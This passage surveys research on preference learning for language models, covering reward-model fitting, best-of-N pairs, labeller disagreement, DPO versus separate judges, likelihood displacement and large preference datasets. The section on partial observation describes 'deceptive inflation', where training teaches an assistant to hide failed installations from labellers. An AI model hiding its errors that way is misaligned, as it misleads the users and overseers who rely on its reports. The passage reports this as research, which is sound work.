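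Training still produces scores. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the usual loss is a constant plus a multiple of the average KL divergence between the real and predicted win rates, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. Minimizing this loss therefore means finding the Bradley–Terry scores whose predicted win rates are closest to the real ones by this measure, and those scores depend on which comparisons the developer collected.

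If the three pairs in the cycle appear equally often, the closest fit gives all three responses the same score. Now suppose that A and B appear together ten times as often as either of the other pairs, while the labellers' preferences stay the same. The fitted scores then predict that A beats B 64% of the time, close to the true 67%, but they place C between A and B, which reverses the labellers' preference in both of the other pairs.

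Pukdee and colleagues confirmed this behaviour with artificial data. They trained on two sets of win rates, one that fitted the Bradley–Terry model and an altered one that didn't. The same scores came closest to fitting both sets, and with 131,072 comparisons, training approached those scores in both cases. The average error in the predicted win rates fell to 2.8 percentage points when the win rates fitted the model, but only to 6.6 points when they didn't.

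### Which comparisons carry over to new pairs

Even when the assumption holds, the theorem guarantees the right win rates only for the kinds of pairs in the data. If labellers only compare two polite answers or two rude ones, a reward model could add ten points to every rude answer and still predict every comparison equally well. A few comparisons between polite and rude answers would rule this out, and the way the network generalises might too.

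Two quantities determine how accurately a reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons. The first is the margin, the gap between two responses' true scores. If the error in the estimated gap is smaller than the margin, the reward model still ranks the pair correctly.

The second is connectivity. It compares how much two reward models disagree on the training pairs with how much they disagree on the responses that matter in testing. Connectivity is the lowest ratio of the first to the second among all pairs of reward models that training could produce. When it is low, two reward models can agree on almost all the training data and still rank the test responses very differently. Pukdee and colleagues' bound on the estimation error is inversely proportional to connectivity.

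They checked this on four public datasets by training a reward model on 10,000 pairs from each. They tested all four on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, using labels from another reward model:

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
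| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP, a dataset with small margins but high connectivity, beat the two safety datasets. This supports the theory only weakly, because UltraFeedback had the advantage of matching the test, and PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF despite having much lower connectivity. In the artificial experiments, low connectivity reliably predicted poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. A developer can therefore treat low connectivity as a warning sign, and should preferably check for it before paying for labels.

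### Pairs built by best-of-N

Developers often make pairs by sampling N responses from a model, choosing the best, and rejecting either the worst or a random one of the rest. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar work out what a reward model learns from these pairs.

They start with a simplified version in which the rejected response is a fresh sample from the same model. The two responses are then independent, so the Bradley–Terry model applies. Let F(y) be the share of the model's responses that are no better than y. If each individual response is rare, their result is approximately

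r(y) = (N − 1) · log F(y) + constant.

The scores preserve the true ranking, but they measure a response's rank among the model's own samples. A response better than 90% of a poor model's output gets the same score as one better than 90% of an excellent model's output. The size of the gaps between scores also depends on N, even if the person choosing the best response has the same opinions throughout. The gap between a response at the 90th percentile and one at the median is 0.59 when N is 2 and 4.1 when N is 8, so the predicted win rate rises from 64% to 98%.

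Developers draw both responses in a pair from the same set of N samples, so the chosen and rejected responses are not independent. If the selector never makes a mistake, the better response wins every time, and no finite score gap predicts a win rate of 100%. Training would therefore keep widening the gaps unless the scores were limited. With such a limit, the difference from the simplified version shrinks as N grows. The bound on the squared difference falls in proportion to 1/(N − 1) when the rejected response is picked at random, and exponentially when it is the worst in the set.

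As N increases, the margins grow roughly in proportion, but the comparisons concentrate on a few responses at the top, or at the top and bottom, so connectivity falls. On artificial data, N = 2 matched or beat larger values once there were at least 8,192 pairs. On real prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, larger N helped when pairs were scarce, and small N never overtook larger N. A reward model trained on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 was as accurate as one trained on 8,192 pairs with N = 2, but it required generating twice as much text.

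Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when they are easy to get. This advice depends on how labellers find the best response. The paper's estimate of about log₂ N comparisons is actually the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, which takes N − 1 comparisons in total. At N = 16, each pair takes 15 comparisons, so a large N saves labour only if people can pick the best of 16 responses almost at a glance. They may be able to do this with images, but probably not with long answers.

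The choice of model to sample from also matters, because the gap between two responses is wider when many of the model's responses fall between them in quality. In a test on safety data, including more low-scoring responses improved the reward model, and including more high-scoring ones made it clearly worse.

### From an accurate judge to a good policy

Training against a reward model that predicts comparisons very accurately can still produce a bad policy. Researchers measure a policy's quality by its regret, which is how far its true average score falls below the best achievable. The reward model's error is averaged over the responses in the data, but regret depends on the responses the trained policy produces.

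Suppose a reward model correctly scores 999 of 1,000 responses, all equally good. The remaining response is a fluent fabrication, which the model overrates, scoring it one point above the others. The model's average error is tiny, but the optimal policy raises the share of fabrications from 0.1% to about 0.3% at β = 1, and to 96% at β = 0.1.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that this problem can persist however much data there is. They assume that the true score is a weighted sum of known features, as when developers train only a network's last layer. Ordinary training then estimates the score well on average over the comparisons. But they construct a case with four possible responses in which picking the response with the highest estimated score gives an average regret of at least 0.1, for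 any number of comparisons greater than one.

A large set of comparisons can still leave a ranking uncertain if it rarely includes some responses. Suppose labellers compare A (true score 2) with B a million times, but compare A with C (true score −0.5) only once. C has an 8% chance of winning that comparison. If it does, ordinary training ranks C above A, and a policy that always picks the top-ranked response loses 2.5 points. The average loss is about 0.19 points, and another million comparisons of A with B wouldn't reduce it.

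Zhu and colleagues solve this with pessimism, judging each policy by the lowest score still plausible given the data. One lucky win leaves C's score very uncertain, so its lowest plausible value is poor and the policy still chooses A. In their four-response example, the regret then shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. In general, the guarantee requires the data to cover the best policy's responses well, but the data doesn't have to cover every bad response well.

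Nobody can run their algorithm exactly on a large neural network. They suggest that InstructGPT's KL penalty has a similar effect, but the penalty is only a rough substitute. The KL divergence measures how unusual a response is for the reference model, not how often labellers compared responses like it. These can differ a great deal if the compared responses came from other models.

### When labellers disagree

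The three labellers whose rankings form a cycle illustrate an old problem in voting theory. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow published an impossibility theorem, which Lambert lists among the limits of fitting a score to preferences. According to the theorem, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking and also meet three modest conditions. The rule must respect unanimous preferences, must not let one person always decide, and must order any two options based only on how people rank those two.

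Preference training usually violates the last condition. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that if labellers compare all pairs equally often, a reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, which is a response's average chance of beating the other responses. This corresponds to the voting method of the same name.

For example, 60% of labellers might rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C, so its average is 70%. The reward model ranks B first, although most labellers prefer A. If C weren't in the data, A would come first. The majority could also put A first by falsely ranking B last, which would cut B's average to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that labellers have an incentive to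 misreport their preferences in this way.

A majority vote can also be the wrong standard. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions assistant. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income American students pay for college. Leaving out this information slightly improves the answers for most users but greatly harms the few who need it. The researchers prove that preference training ranks responses by their average value to users if people's deviations from that average are independent and follow the same reasonable distribution for every response. The grant example breaks this condition because opinions differ much more about the grant than about other content. In general, if comparisons record only which response each person values more, no method can always recover the ranking by average value.

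People seldom pick a response they strongly dislike, so the random variation in their choices gives some information about how strongly they feel. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) work out how much this helps in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. In their model, each user gives every response a value between 0 and 1 and chooses by the Bradley–Terry model, with a gap of s times the difference in value. (They write s as β, which is unrelated to the penalty β.) A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the method achieves.

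Suppose s is 10, and one answer mentions a grant while many others don't. For the 9% of users who need the grant, that answer is worth 1 and the others nothing. For the remaining 91% of users, the grant answer is worth nothing and each other answer is worth 0.02. When the grant answer is compared with another, the first group almost always chooses it and the second chooses it 45% of the time, so it wins 0.09 × 1 + 0.91 × 0.45, or 50%, of its comparisons. Its average value is 0.09, about five times the 0.018 of each other answer, but this difference can't be seen in the win rate. If only 8% of users needed the grant, the answer would win 49.4% of its comparisons. A reward model would then rank it last, and strong optimisation would remove it.

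The cause is the shape of the curve that turns values into choices. No one can choose an answer more than 100% of the time, so a very strong preference counts for little more than a fairly strong one. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

when there are many responses. This is about 5 when s is 10, but only 1.08 when s is 1, because noisier choices carry more information about strength.

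RLHF can do much worse than this minimum, and so can DPO, which is equivalent to RLHF in Gölz and colleagues' analysis. For large s, RLHF's distortion is at least about s, twice the minimum, even without a limit on KL divergence, and it can grow exponentially when there is one. In their example, labellers mostly compare two rare responses, a and b, with a third response, c, and seldom with each other. The reward model therefore learns the scores of a and b mainly from how they do against c, and ranks them wrongly. Without the KL limit, the policy would choose c, but the reference model almost never writes c, so the limit forces a choice between a and b. This is a further argument for on-policy data, since labellers should compare the responses that the policy will have to choose between. Gölz and colleagues don't know whether exponential distortion is still possible when the comparisons come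 from the reference model itself.

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum distortion. It looks for a policy whose responses win, on average, at least half their comparisons against those of any other policy within the KL limit, without assigning scores. With the three-way cycle and no KL limit, it would produce A, B and C equally often. All these results concern the worst case, and how much real users lose is still unknown.

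A developer can at least detect disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each response a range of scores, with a mean μ and a standard deviation τ. The chance that A beats B is then

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(τ_A² + τ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They tested this on Anthropic's comparisons, where some labellers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The share of the variation in scores that the responses themselves explained was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined. The drop revealed the conflict even though the reward model had no information about which question each labeller had answered.

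These ranges also helped with safety. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response for 25% of jailbreak prompts. A version that divided possible scores into fixed categories, and judged each response by the bottom 1% of its range, did so for 13%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was slightly lower, at 66.2% against 68.2%. Judging responses by the bottom of their range suits jailbreaks because one group's objection is about harm, but for the college assistant it could suppress the grant information for everyone.

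### Labellers who see only part of what happened

Labellers may also agree completely and still reward the wrong behaviour because they can't see everything the assistant did. Lang and colleagues give the example of an assistant asked to install software while the labeller reads only a log. The assistant can install the software normally, skip the installation, or install it with a command that hides error messages.

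Suppose the installation works half the time, and the labeller values a success at 1, a failure with a visible error at −0.5, a hidden failure at −1 and a skipped installation at 0. Installing normally is worth 0.25 on average, and hiding errors is worth 0. But the labeller can't tell a hidden failure from a skipped installation, because neither leaves a message in the log. If the labeller thinks an empty log means a hidden failure with probability p, an empty log looks worth −p. Hiding errors then seems worth 0.5 − 0.5p, which is more than 0.25 whenever p is below one half, so a labeller who thinks hidden failures are that unlikely trains the assistant to hide its errors.

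Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The policy makes labellers overestimate its results more than they otherwise would, and so scores better. The opposite fault is overjustification, when the policy does worse work to stop labellers from underestimating it. For example, an assistant might fill the log with details the user doesn't want, because the labeller would take a short log as a sign that it had done nothing. Lang and colleagues prove that if what happened fully determines what the labeller sees, every policy that is optimal for RLHF but not truly optimal has at least one of these faults, compared with any truly optimal policy that isn't also optimal for RLHF. The problem comes from the comparisons, so it also affects DPO.

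Knowing exactly what the labeller believes would help but might not be enough. In the installation example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error. Comparisons therefore determine only the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by the labeller's beliefs. A reward model could give a very high score to success by an assistant that would have hidden an error, lower the score for the other kind of success to compensate, and still predict every choice. In a small simulation, taking the labeller's beliefs into account led to the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary training had failed. One of those three was partly luck, because the comparisons had left the scores ambiguous.

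The simplest protection is to show labellers more, such as the full record of the assistant's commands, the pages it read and the results of its tests. Where this is too expensive to do for every comparison, Lang and colleagues suggest combining judgements based on partial information with a smaller number based on full information.

### Checking the conditions on real data

Most comparison datasets contain too few repeated judgements to show whether these conditions hold. Testing whether odds multiply as the Bradley–Terry model requires takes many judgements of each of the three pairs among the same three responses. If the first two pairs imply that A should beat C 80% of the time and the true figure is 70%, detecting the difference reliably takes about 400 labels for each pair, while HelpSteer2 collected three to five. A developer could combine smaller tests over thousands of prompts, which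 would show whether the model fits on average but not for which prompts it fails.

Pukdee and colleagues suggest testing whether the chosen and rejected responses are independent for a given prompt. Standard statistical tests exist, but they may not work well on data as complex as text. It's easier to look at how someone made the pairs. For example, editing a rejected response to produce the chosen one makes them dependent, so the Bradley–Terry model may not fit.

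To test for disagreement, developers need to record who made each comparison and collect several from each person. Collecting several also removes part of the limit that Gölz and colleagues found, because their proof for all methods covers only users who make a single comparison. To check for partial observation, developers could have a second group of labellers judge a random sample of the same pairs with full information. Systematic differences between the two groups' choices would be direct evidence of what the first group had missed.

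The way a developer asks for comparisons can also change how well they fit a given standard. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare short sequences of moves by a simulated vehicle. People could judge a sequence by the rewards collected along the way or by how close each decision was to the best one available. Training people to use one of these standards made their choices follow it closely, and rewording the question sometimes had a smaller effect. But when people had to apply their training to a new task, their choices no longer fitted either standard, perhaps because they were tired. The standards differ mainly when a task has many steps, so the result matters more for judging an assistant's long pieces of work than its single answers.

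## Whether a separate judge does better than direct training

Direct training on comparisons often works worse than training against a reward model fitted to the same comparisons. In theory, it should work at least as well. The data-processing inequality, a result in information theory, says that processing data can lose information but never add any, so the reward model can't provide information that the comparisons lack. New responses from the policy add none either if only the reward model scores them.

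### When the two methods must agree

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (*All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, 2025) prove that, under certain conditions, training with a separate judge, or reward model, produces the same policy as direct training. Their basic theorem replaces the reference model with a reward for keeping responses varied. The policy scores a response by its log-probability, log π(y | x), and the key assumption is that the reward model can represent exactly the same scoring functions as the policy. Both methods then search the same set for the function that best fits the same comparisons, so they find the same one. Reinforcement learning turns a score r into the policy exp(r)/Z, so if r is log π, the result is π again.

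A second theorem includes the reference model again and also assumes that the network can represent the policies that best fit the data. Both theorems require perfect optimisation, but they hold for any number of comparisons and whichever responses those comparisons cover.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out what happens when the networks are too limited. With unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, they find:

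| | Policy can represent the ideal policy | Policy can't |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model can represent the true scores | Both methods find the ideal policy | A separate judge does at least as well, and sometimes better |
| Reward model can't | Direct training does at least as well, and sometimes better | Either can win |

A judge much smaller than the policy is a likely weak point. InstructGPT's had 6 billion parameters, against 175 billion for the largest policy.

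### The same comparisons with and without a judge

Swamy and colleagues tested whether the two methods also perform equally well in practice, using the Reddit summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected and Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. The judge was a reward model that started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint as the policy, learned from the same comparisons and had one extra layer. The policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the judge ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair. The researchers then ran DPO on the new pairs with the same settings as on the original ones. Only the data differed, so a difference between DPO and PPO can't explain the result.

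When GPT-4o compared the summaries, the model trained with a separate judge had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher than the one trained directly. The gap stayed roughly constant as the fraction of comparisons used for training shrank. A model already trained with DPO also improved after more training on its own summaries, ranked by a judge that had learned from the same comparisons.

The researchers then examined the usual explanations. One is that a policy learns more from its own responses than from other models' responses. They object, without testing this experimentally, that the judge's marks on the policy's own responses contain no new information about what people prefer. Another explanation is that DPO fails to keep the policy close to the reference model when the comparisons have poor coverage. But both versions used the same penalty, and in earlier work adding an explicit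 KL penalty to DPO had not fully closed the gap.

Nearly tripling the training set with judge-ranked summaries of other posts barely changed the win rate. This is some evidence against the idea that fresh pairs make optimisation easier even when they are redundant, since more pairs should then have helped more.

Perhaps reward models make better use of varied data. To test this, the researchers built a narrow dataset in which the fine-tuned starting model wrote every summary and GPT-4o chose the better ones. A judge trained on this dataset could still improve a finished DPO policy, but when they trained from the starting model, using the judge only matched direct training. They find this unsurprising, since the judge was scoring the same kind of summaries that GPT-4o had already assessed. But the same result would be expected if much of the judge's usual advantage came from training on the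 policy's own responses, so the experiment doesn't rule that explanation out.

The remaining suggestion was that judges generalise better to unfamiliar responses. They picked better summaries from new samples than DPO's implicit reward did. But they were also more accurate on held-out comparisons similar to the training data, which leaves open why a judge learns more from the same data.

### Judging can be easier to learn than writing

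Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging responses well is often a simpler function than writing them well. They give the example of a maze, where judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but finding one requires knowing which way to turn at every point. A reward model only has to score finished responses, whereas DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so the probability of each token must already reflect how the rest of the response is likely to turn out.

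Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complicated ones, even when they are large enough to represent both. Fitting a reward model therefore tends to produce a simple judge, and reinforcement learning then looks for the policy that judge scores highest. Direct training has to search among all policies, including many that no simple judge would score highest. It would reach the same result if it searched only the policies that are optimal for simple judges, but the researchers know of no way to impose that limit without training a judge first.

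If this explanation is right, a separate judge should give no advantage when writing is as easy as judging. The researchers tested this with two-word summaries, and the judge improved the win rate by only about one point. There should also be no advantage when judging is as hard as writing. To test this, they ranked summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a single reference summary. A judge would have to know the reference, and anyone who knew it could copy it. The judge gave no improvement, although a second pass of direct training raised the score slightly, so the policy still had room to improve. The advantage should also disappear with unlimited comparisons and grow on long tasks that require planning.

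The two-word result could also be explained by coverage, since there are far fewer possible short summaries and a fixed dataset covers them much better. This explains the ROUGE-L result less well, because those summaries were of normal length. The starting model had written all the summaries in the ROUGE-L dataset, but it had also written those in the narrow GPT-4o dataset, where a judge improved the DPO policy. The earlier explanation fits the results of these tests better than its rivals do, but the tests covered only summarisation and fairly small models.

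Shi and colleagues give a mathematical example of the same effect. Suppose the true score depends on only k of d features, and there are n comparisons. DPO's error is at least proportional to d/n, because the policy's parameters obscure how few features matter. Reward-model training can take advantage of the small number of relevant features to reduce the error to roughly (k log d)/n. With 10,000 features, 10 of which matter, and 100,000 comparisons, these formulas give 0.1 for DPO and 0.001 for the reward model, ignoring constants. A more practical way of fitting the reward model has an error bound of √((k log d)/n), or about 0.03.

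### How much the judge contributes by itself

In the summary experiment, the version with a judge differed from direct training in two ways, since the judge marked the pairs and the policy wrote the responses in them. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, separated the two. They re-marked Anthropic's dialogue comparisons with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, which served as the true standard, and trained Pythia 2.8B on them in several ways:

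| Training | Average win rate | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on the original pairs and marks | 63.3% | 0.92 |
| DPO on the original pairs, with the judge's probabilities added | 68.0% | 1.55 |
| Three rounds of DPO on fresh pairs marked by the judge | 72.7% | 2.67 |

Adding the judge's probabilities to DPO's training targets closed half the gap without any new responses. DPO normally aims for a 100% probability that the chosen response is better. This method instead aims for a weighted average of that 100% and the judge's probability. If the judge gives the chosen response a 60% chance and the two have equal weight, the target is 80%. Reducing every target by the same amount made the results worse than ordinary DPO, so the benefit came from the judge's estimates for individual pairs.

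In another test, the researchers flipped the marks at random. The policy memorised them completely, while the judge's accuracy stayed at chance. The judge's last layer has one weight for each dimension of the network's internal state, whereas the policy's has one for each combination of dimension and token in the vocabulary. These extra weights make it easier for the policy to fit noise.

A judge can also make results worse. When the researchers flipped 30% of the marks, the method with fresh pairs still beat DPO, by 54.4% to 49.1%. At 45%, close to random, the method with fresh pairs fell to 11.3% and DPO to 37.6%, because each round of training built on the judge's mistakes. These results probably overstate the judge's benefit a little, since the true standard was itself a reward model of the same form. With larger models and ordinary data, adding the judge's probabilities helped less,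 raising Llama 3 8B's length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, from 18.2% to 19.3%.

### When the chosen response becomes less likely

Direct training also has a fault of its own, in that its loss can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely. Suppose β is 0.1 and both responses in a pair start with a log-probability of −20. Both implicit rewards are then zero, and the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.69. After training, the chosen response is at −24, which makes it about 55 times less likely than before, and the rejected one is at −40. Their implicit rewards are 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4 and 0.1 × (−20) = −2, so the gap is 1.6 and the loss has fallen to −log σ(1.6), or 0.18.

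Together, these two exact texts had only about four billionths of the probability, so losing it hardly matters in itself. But when training makes one text less likely, it usually makes similar texts less likely too, and the loss function doesn't determine which other responses gain that probability.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and show that it can happen with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1% on average, while words including "Yes" became more likely.

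The cause is how the network represents words. Each word has a vector in the last layer, and a training step moves the model's internal state along the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. Other words gain according to how well their vectors line up with this difference. In an invented example with two dimensions, the first stands for agreement and the second for informality. No is at (−1, 1), Never at (−1, −1) and Yes at (1, 1.5). If No is chosen and Never is rejected, the difference is (0, 2), because the disagreement they share cancels out. The inner product of this difference is 2 with No and 3 with Yes, so Yes gains more than No.

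For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity,

⟨h⁺, h⁻⟩ − ‖h⁺‖²,

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the sums of the network's internal states over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different levels of similarity. The higher the measure, the more the chosen responses lost probability. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict this.

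Pairs can also interfere with each other. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that one training step on a single pair made the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, but a step on the whole dataset made many chosen responses less likely. They attribute this partly to updates from one pair affecting similar responses in others.

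### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

Displacement is often harmless, because the probability may go to answers that are just as good. But Razin and colleagues found a case where it made two assistants, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, refuse fewer unsafe requests after training meant to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and a judge model preferred refusals to answers that complied. Gemma went from refusing 80.5% of the training requests to 54.8%, and Llama went from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on requests held back from training.

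The models already refused most of these requests, so in more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. Training lowered the probability of one refusal and of others similar to it, which left more probability for harmful answers. Reinforcement learning can correct this in a way that training on a fixed set of pairs can't, because the policy would begin to write harmful answers during training and a competent judge would give them low scores.

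Filtering the pairs worked best. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity increased refusals. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusals fell again above that, so this method discards most of the data. Adding a demonstration loss on the chosen responses also prevented the fall, but raised refusals less than filtering did.

The pairs that caused the failure were on-policy, so using on-policy pairs is not enough to prevent it. Generating new pairs throughout training may help. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the chosen responses lost little probability when new pairs were repeatedly generated for mathematics problems. Adding a demonstration loss brought no further benefit. But each pair contained one correct and one incorrect solution, and this clear contrast may have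 mattered as much as the fresh sampling.

In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) change the loss instead, multiplying the rejected response's implicit reward by a number between 0 and 1. With 0.9, the gap in the worked example would be −0.4 + 1.8 = 1.4 instead of 1.6, and making the rejected response less likely would widen it by less. In their experiments, this change made the chosen responses more likely, but the model ranked slightly fewer pairs correctly. They recommend a value close to 1.

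### Comparisons with reinforcement learning

In DPO's first tests, in 2023, it matched or beat PPO with small models. But Swamy and colleagues cite four studies from 2024 in which methods that sample during training beat DPO on fixed pairs. The studies gave different reasons. Tang and colleagues pointed to the value of the policy's own samples, while Xu and colleagues, who compared DPO with PPO, argued that direct training faces a harder optimisation problem.

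Lanchantin and colleagues supplied a cleaner test by varying how often the policy generates new responses. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO and with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). A program marked the mathematics solutions and one existing reward model marked all the chat responses:

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| DPO on fixed pairs | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
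| DPO, new responses from a copy updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, new responses from the latest policy | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

GPT models scored the answers on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. Fresh responses made a large difference, while the choice between DPO and GRPO made a small and inconsistent one. The copy of the model that wrote the fresh responses didn't need to be very recent, since updating it every 100 steps gave 58.9 on Math500. Because the same reward model also scored the fixed pairs, the experiment can't show whether a developer needs a judge. It does show that having one isn't enough, and that "DPO against reinforcement learning" describes the choice poorly. The chat policies also learned to write longer answers, which the reward model scored higher, though the AlpacaEval score corrects for length.

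Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, reaches a similar conclusion about the loss. None of 19 DPO variants did significantly better than ordinary DPO on school mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A version of GRPO scored 58.0%, against 49.1% for DPO. On harder competition problems, all the methods scored within about half a point of each other and GRPO's lead disappeared. Li has no results for reinforcement learning with larger models, and school mathematics has checkable answers, so this is weak evidence about learned judges.

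Training on freshly sampled pairs can also fail. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, used the same reward model to label fixed pairs and pairs generated during training. DPO on the fixed pairs improved steadily and kept its gain, while the version with fresh pairs stayed close to its starting point. The paper attributes this to the policy exploiting the reward model's biases, which is plausible, but unsuitable training settings could also explain the lack of improvement.

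Fresh samples may help partly because they are better responses. Kim and colleagues started from the fine-tuned version of Tulu 3 8B and replaced the chosen responses in a public dataset with the best of the model's own, picked by a reward model. The resulting policy won 52.7% of comparisons against one trained on the original data. After a second round, with chosen responses from the improved policy, it won 58.6%. Their theory suggests that best-of-N samples give a stronger training signal when the policy is far from its target, but that the benefit is less certain when it is close. Better chosen responses also widen the gap with the rejected ones, so the experiment can't show whether the quality of the chosen responses or the size of the gap mattered.

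Developers can also combine the methods, as the Olmo 3 team did by using DPO and then reinforcement learning. Cost also affects the choice. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains a research agent with DPO on about 21,000 fixed pairs, which avoids expensive interaction during training. The agent wrote the attempts and a strong language model scored them, so this method still relies on a judge. The explanation based on judging and writing also predicts that reinforcement learning helps most on long research tasks.

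### An experiment that would settle the dispute

A decisive experiment would start with one current model and one set of human comparisons between that model's own responses. It would use the same loss and the same amount of computation to train five policies:

| Responses in the pairs | Source of the marks |
|---|---|
| Original | People |
| Original | Judge fitted to the human marks |
| Fresh from the current policy | The policy's own implicit reward |
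| Fresh from the current policy | Judge fitted to the human marks |
| Fresh from the current policy | People |

People who had made none of the marks would then compare the results. If fresh responses explain the advantage, marking them with the policy's implicit reward should work about as well as marking them with the judge. The summary experiments are weak evidence that it would work less well. In them, a DPO policy's implicit reward could pick out better summaries from the policy's own samples, but a separate judge picked even better ones. Comparison with the policy trained on fresh human marks would show how much the judge's errors worsen the results.

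The researchers would need to repeat all this with short and long responses and with increasing numbers of human comparisons. If judges help because judging is easier to learn than writing, their advantage should be largest for long responses and should shrink as comparisons are added. If the advantage didn't change with the number of comparisons, on tasks where the policy could learn to write well from them, that would count against this explanation.

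## Whether millions of comparisons make the result reliable

Preference datasets have grown enormously since the first assistants, mainly because developers stopped paying a person to make each comparison. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) took 15 million pairs from votes on a question-and-answer website. A few months later, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gathered 40 million pairs from public datasets.

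| Dataset | Year | Size | Who or what made the marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 2020 | 64,832 comparisons | Paid labellers |
| InstructGPT | 2022 | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts | Paid labellers |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | Over 1 million comparisons | Paid annotators |
| WorldPM | 2025 | 15 million pairs | Votes by StackExchange users |
| SynPref-40M (Skywork) | 2025 | 40 million pairs, 26 million after curation | Mostly models, with checks by models and a small team of people |

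The growth is slightly smaller than it looks, because each InstructGPT ranking covered four to nine responses, so the rankings contain at least 200,000 pairs in total.

### Fifteen million forum votes

Wang and colleagues paired replies to the same StackExchange question and treated the one with more upvotes, net of downvotes, as the chosen response. They had first compared StackExchange, Reddit and Quora by training a 7-billion-parameter judge on 800,000 pairs from each. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the StackExchange judge scored 84.4%, the Reddit judge 77.0% and the Quora judge 69.0%. A judge trained only on StackExchange's mathematics forum scored 83.3%, although much of the test doesn't involve mathematics.

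They then trained models of three sizes on all 15 million pairs, using each pair once, and tracked the loss on tests of three kinds:

| Test | 1.5B model | 7B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting planted errors and fluent but irrelevant answers | Improved steadily | Improved steadily | Improved steadily |
| Picking the correct answer (six tests of code, mathematics, knowledge and instruction-following) | Improved on none | Improved slightly on two, got worse on some harder ones | Improved on all six |
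| Predicting the preferences of people or GPT-4 | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |

The preference tests used choices made by visitors to Chatbot Arena (a website where people compare chatbots), by trained annotators for HelpSteer2, and by GPT-4. On all three sets of choices, the loss soon levelled off or began to rise.

The researchers suspect that what the judge learns about style conflicts with what some preference tests favor. Early in training, the judge relied heavily on length. On held-back forum pairs where voters had preferred the longer reply, it was right 82% of the time almost from the start. On pairs where voters had preferred the shorter reply, its accuracy began at 57% and improved slowly, while its accuracy on the first group held steady. More data therefore taught it to rely less on length. A judge that learns to do so will seem to get no better on a preference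 test if the people or models behind the test like long answers.

Researchers used judges from different points in training to pick the best of 256 responses. On AlpacaEval, where the grader is told only to choose the best output from a human perspective, the 72B judge's picks did best after just 0.6 million training pairs. On Arena-Hard, where the grader is told to look for concise answers, its picks kept improving until 10 million pairs.

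But style can't be the whole explanation. When Wang and colleagues corrected the scores for length and formatting, the 72B judge beat the 7B one on two of the three preference tests, but more training data still didn't help, which they call an open question. The HelpSteer2 results also showed no improvement, and the correction barely changed them, so a bias toward length can't explain them.

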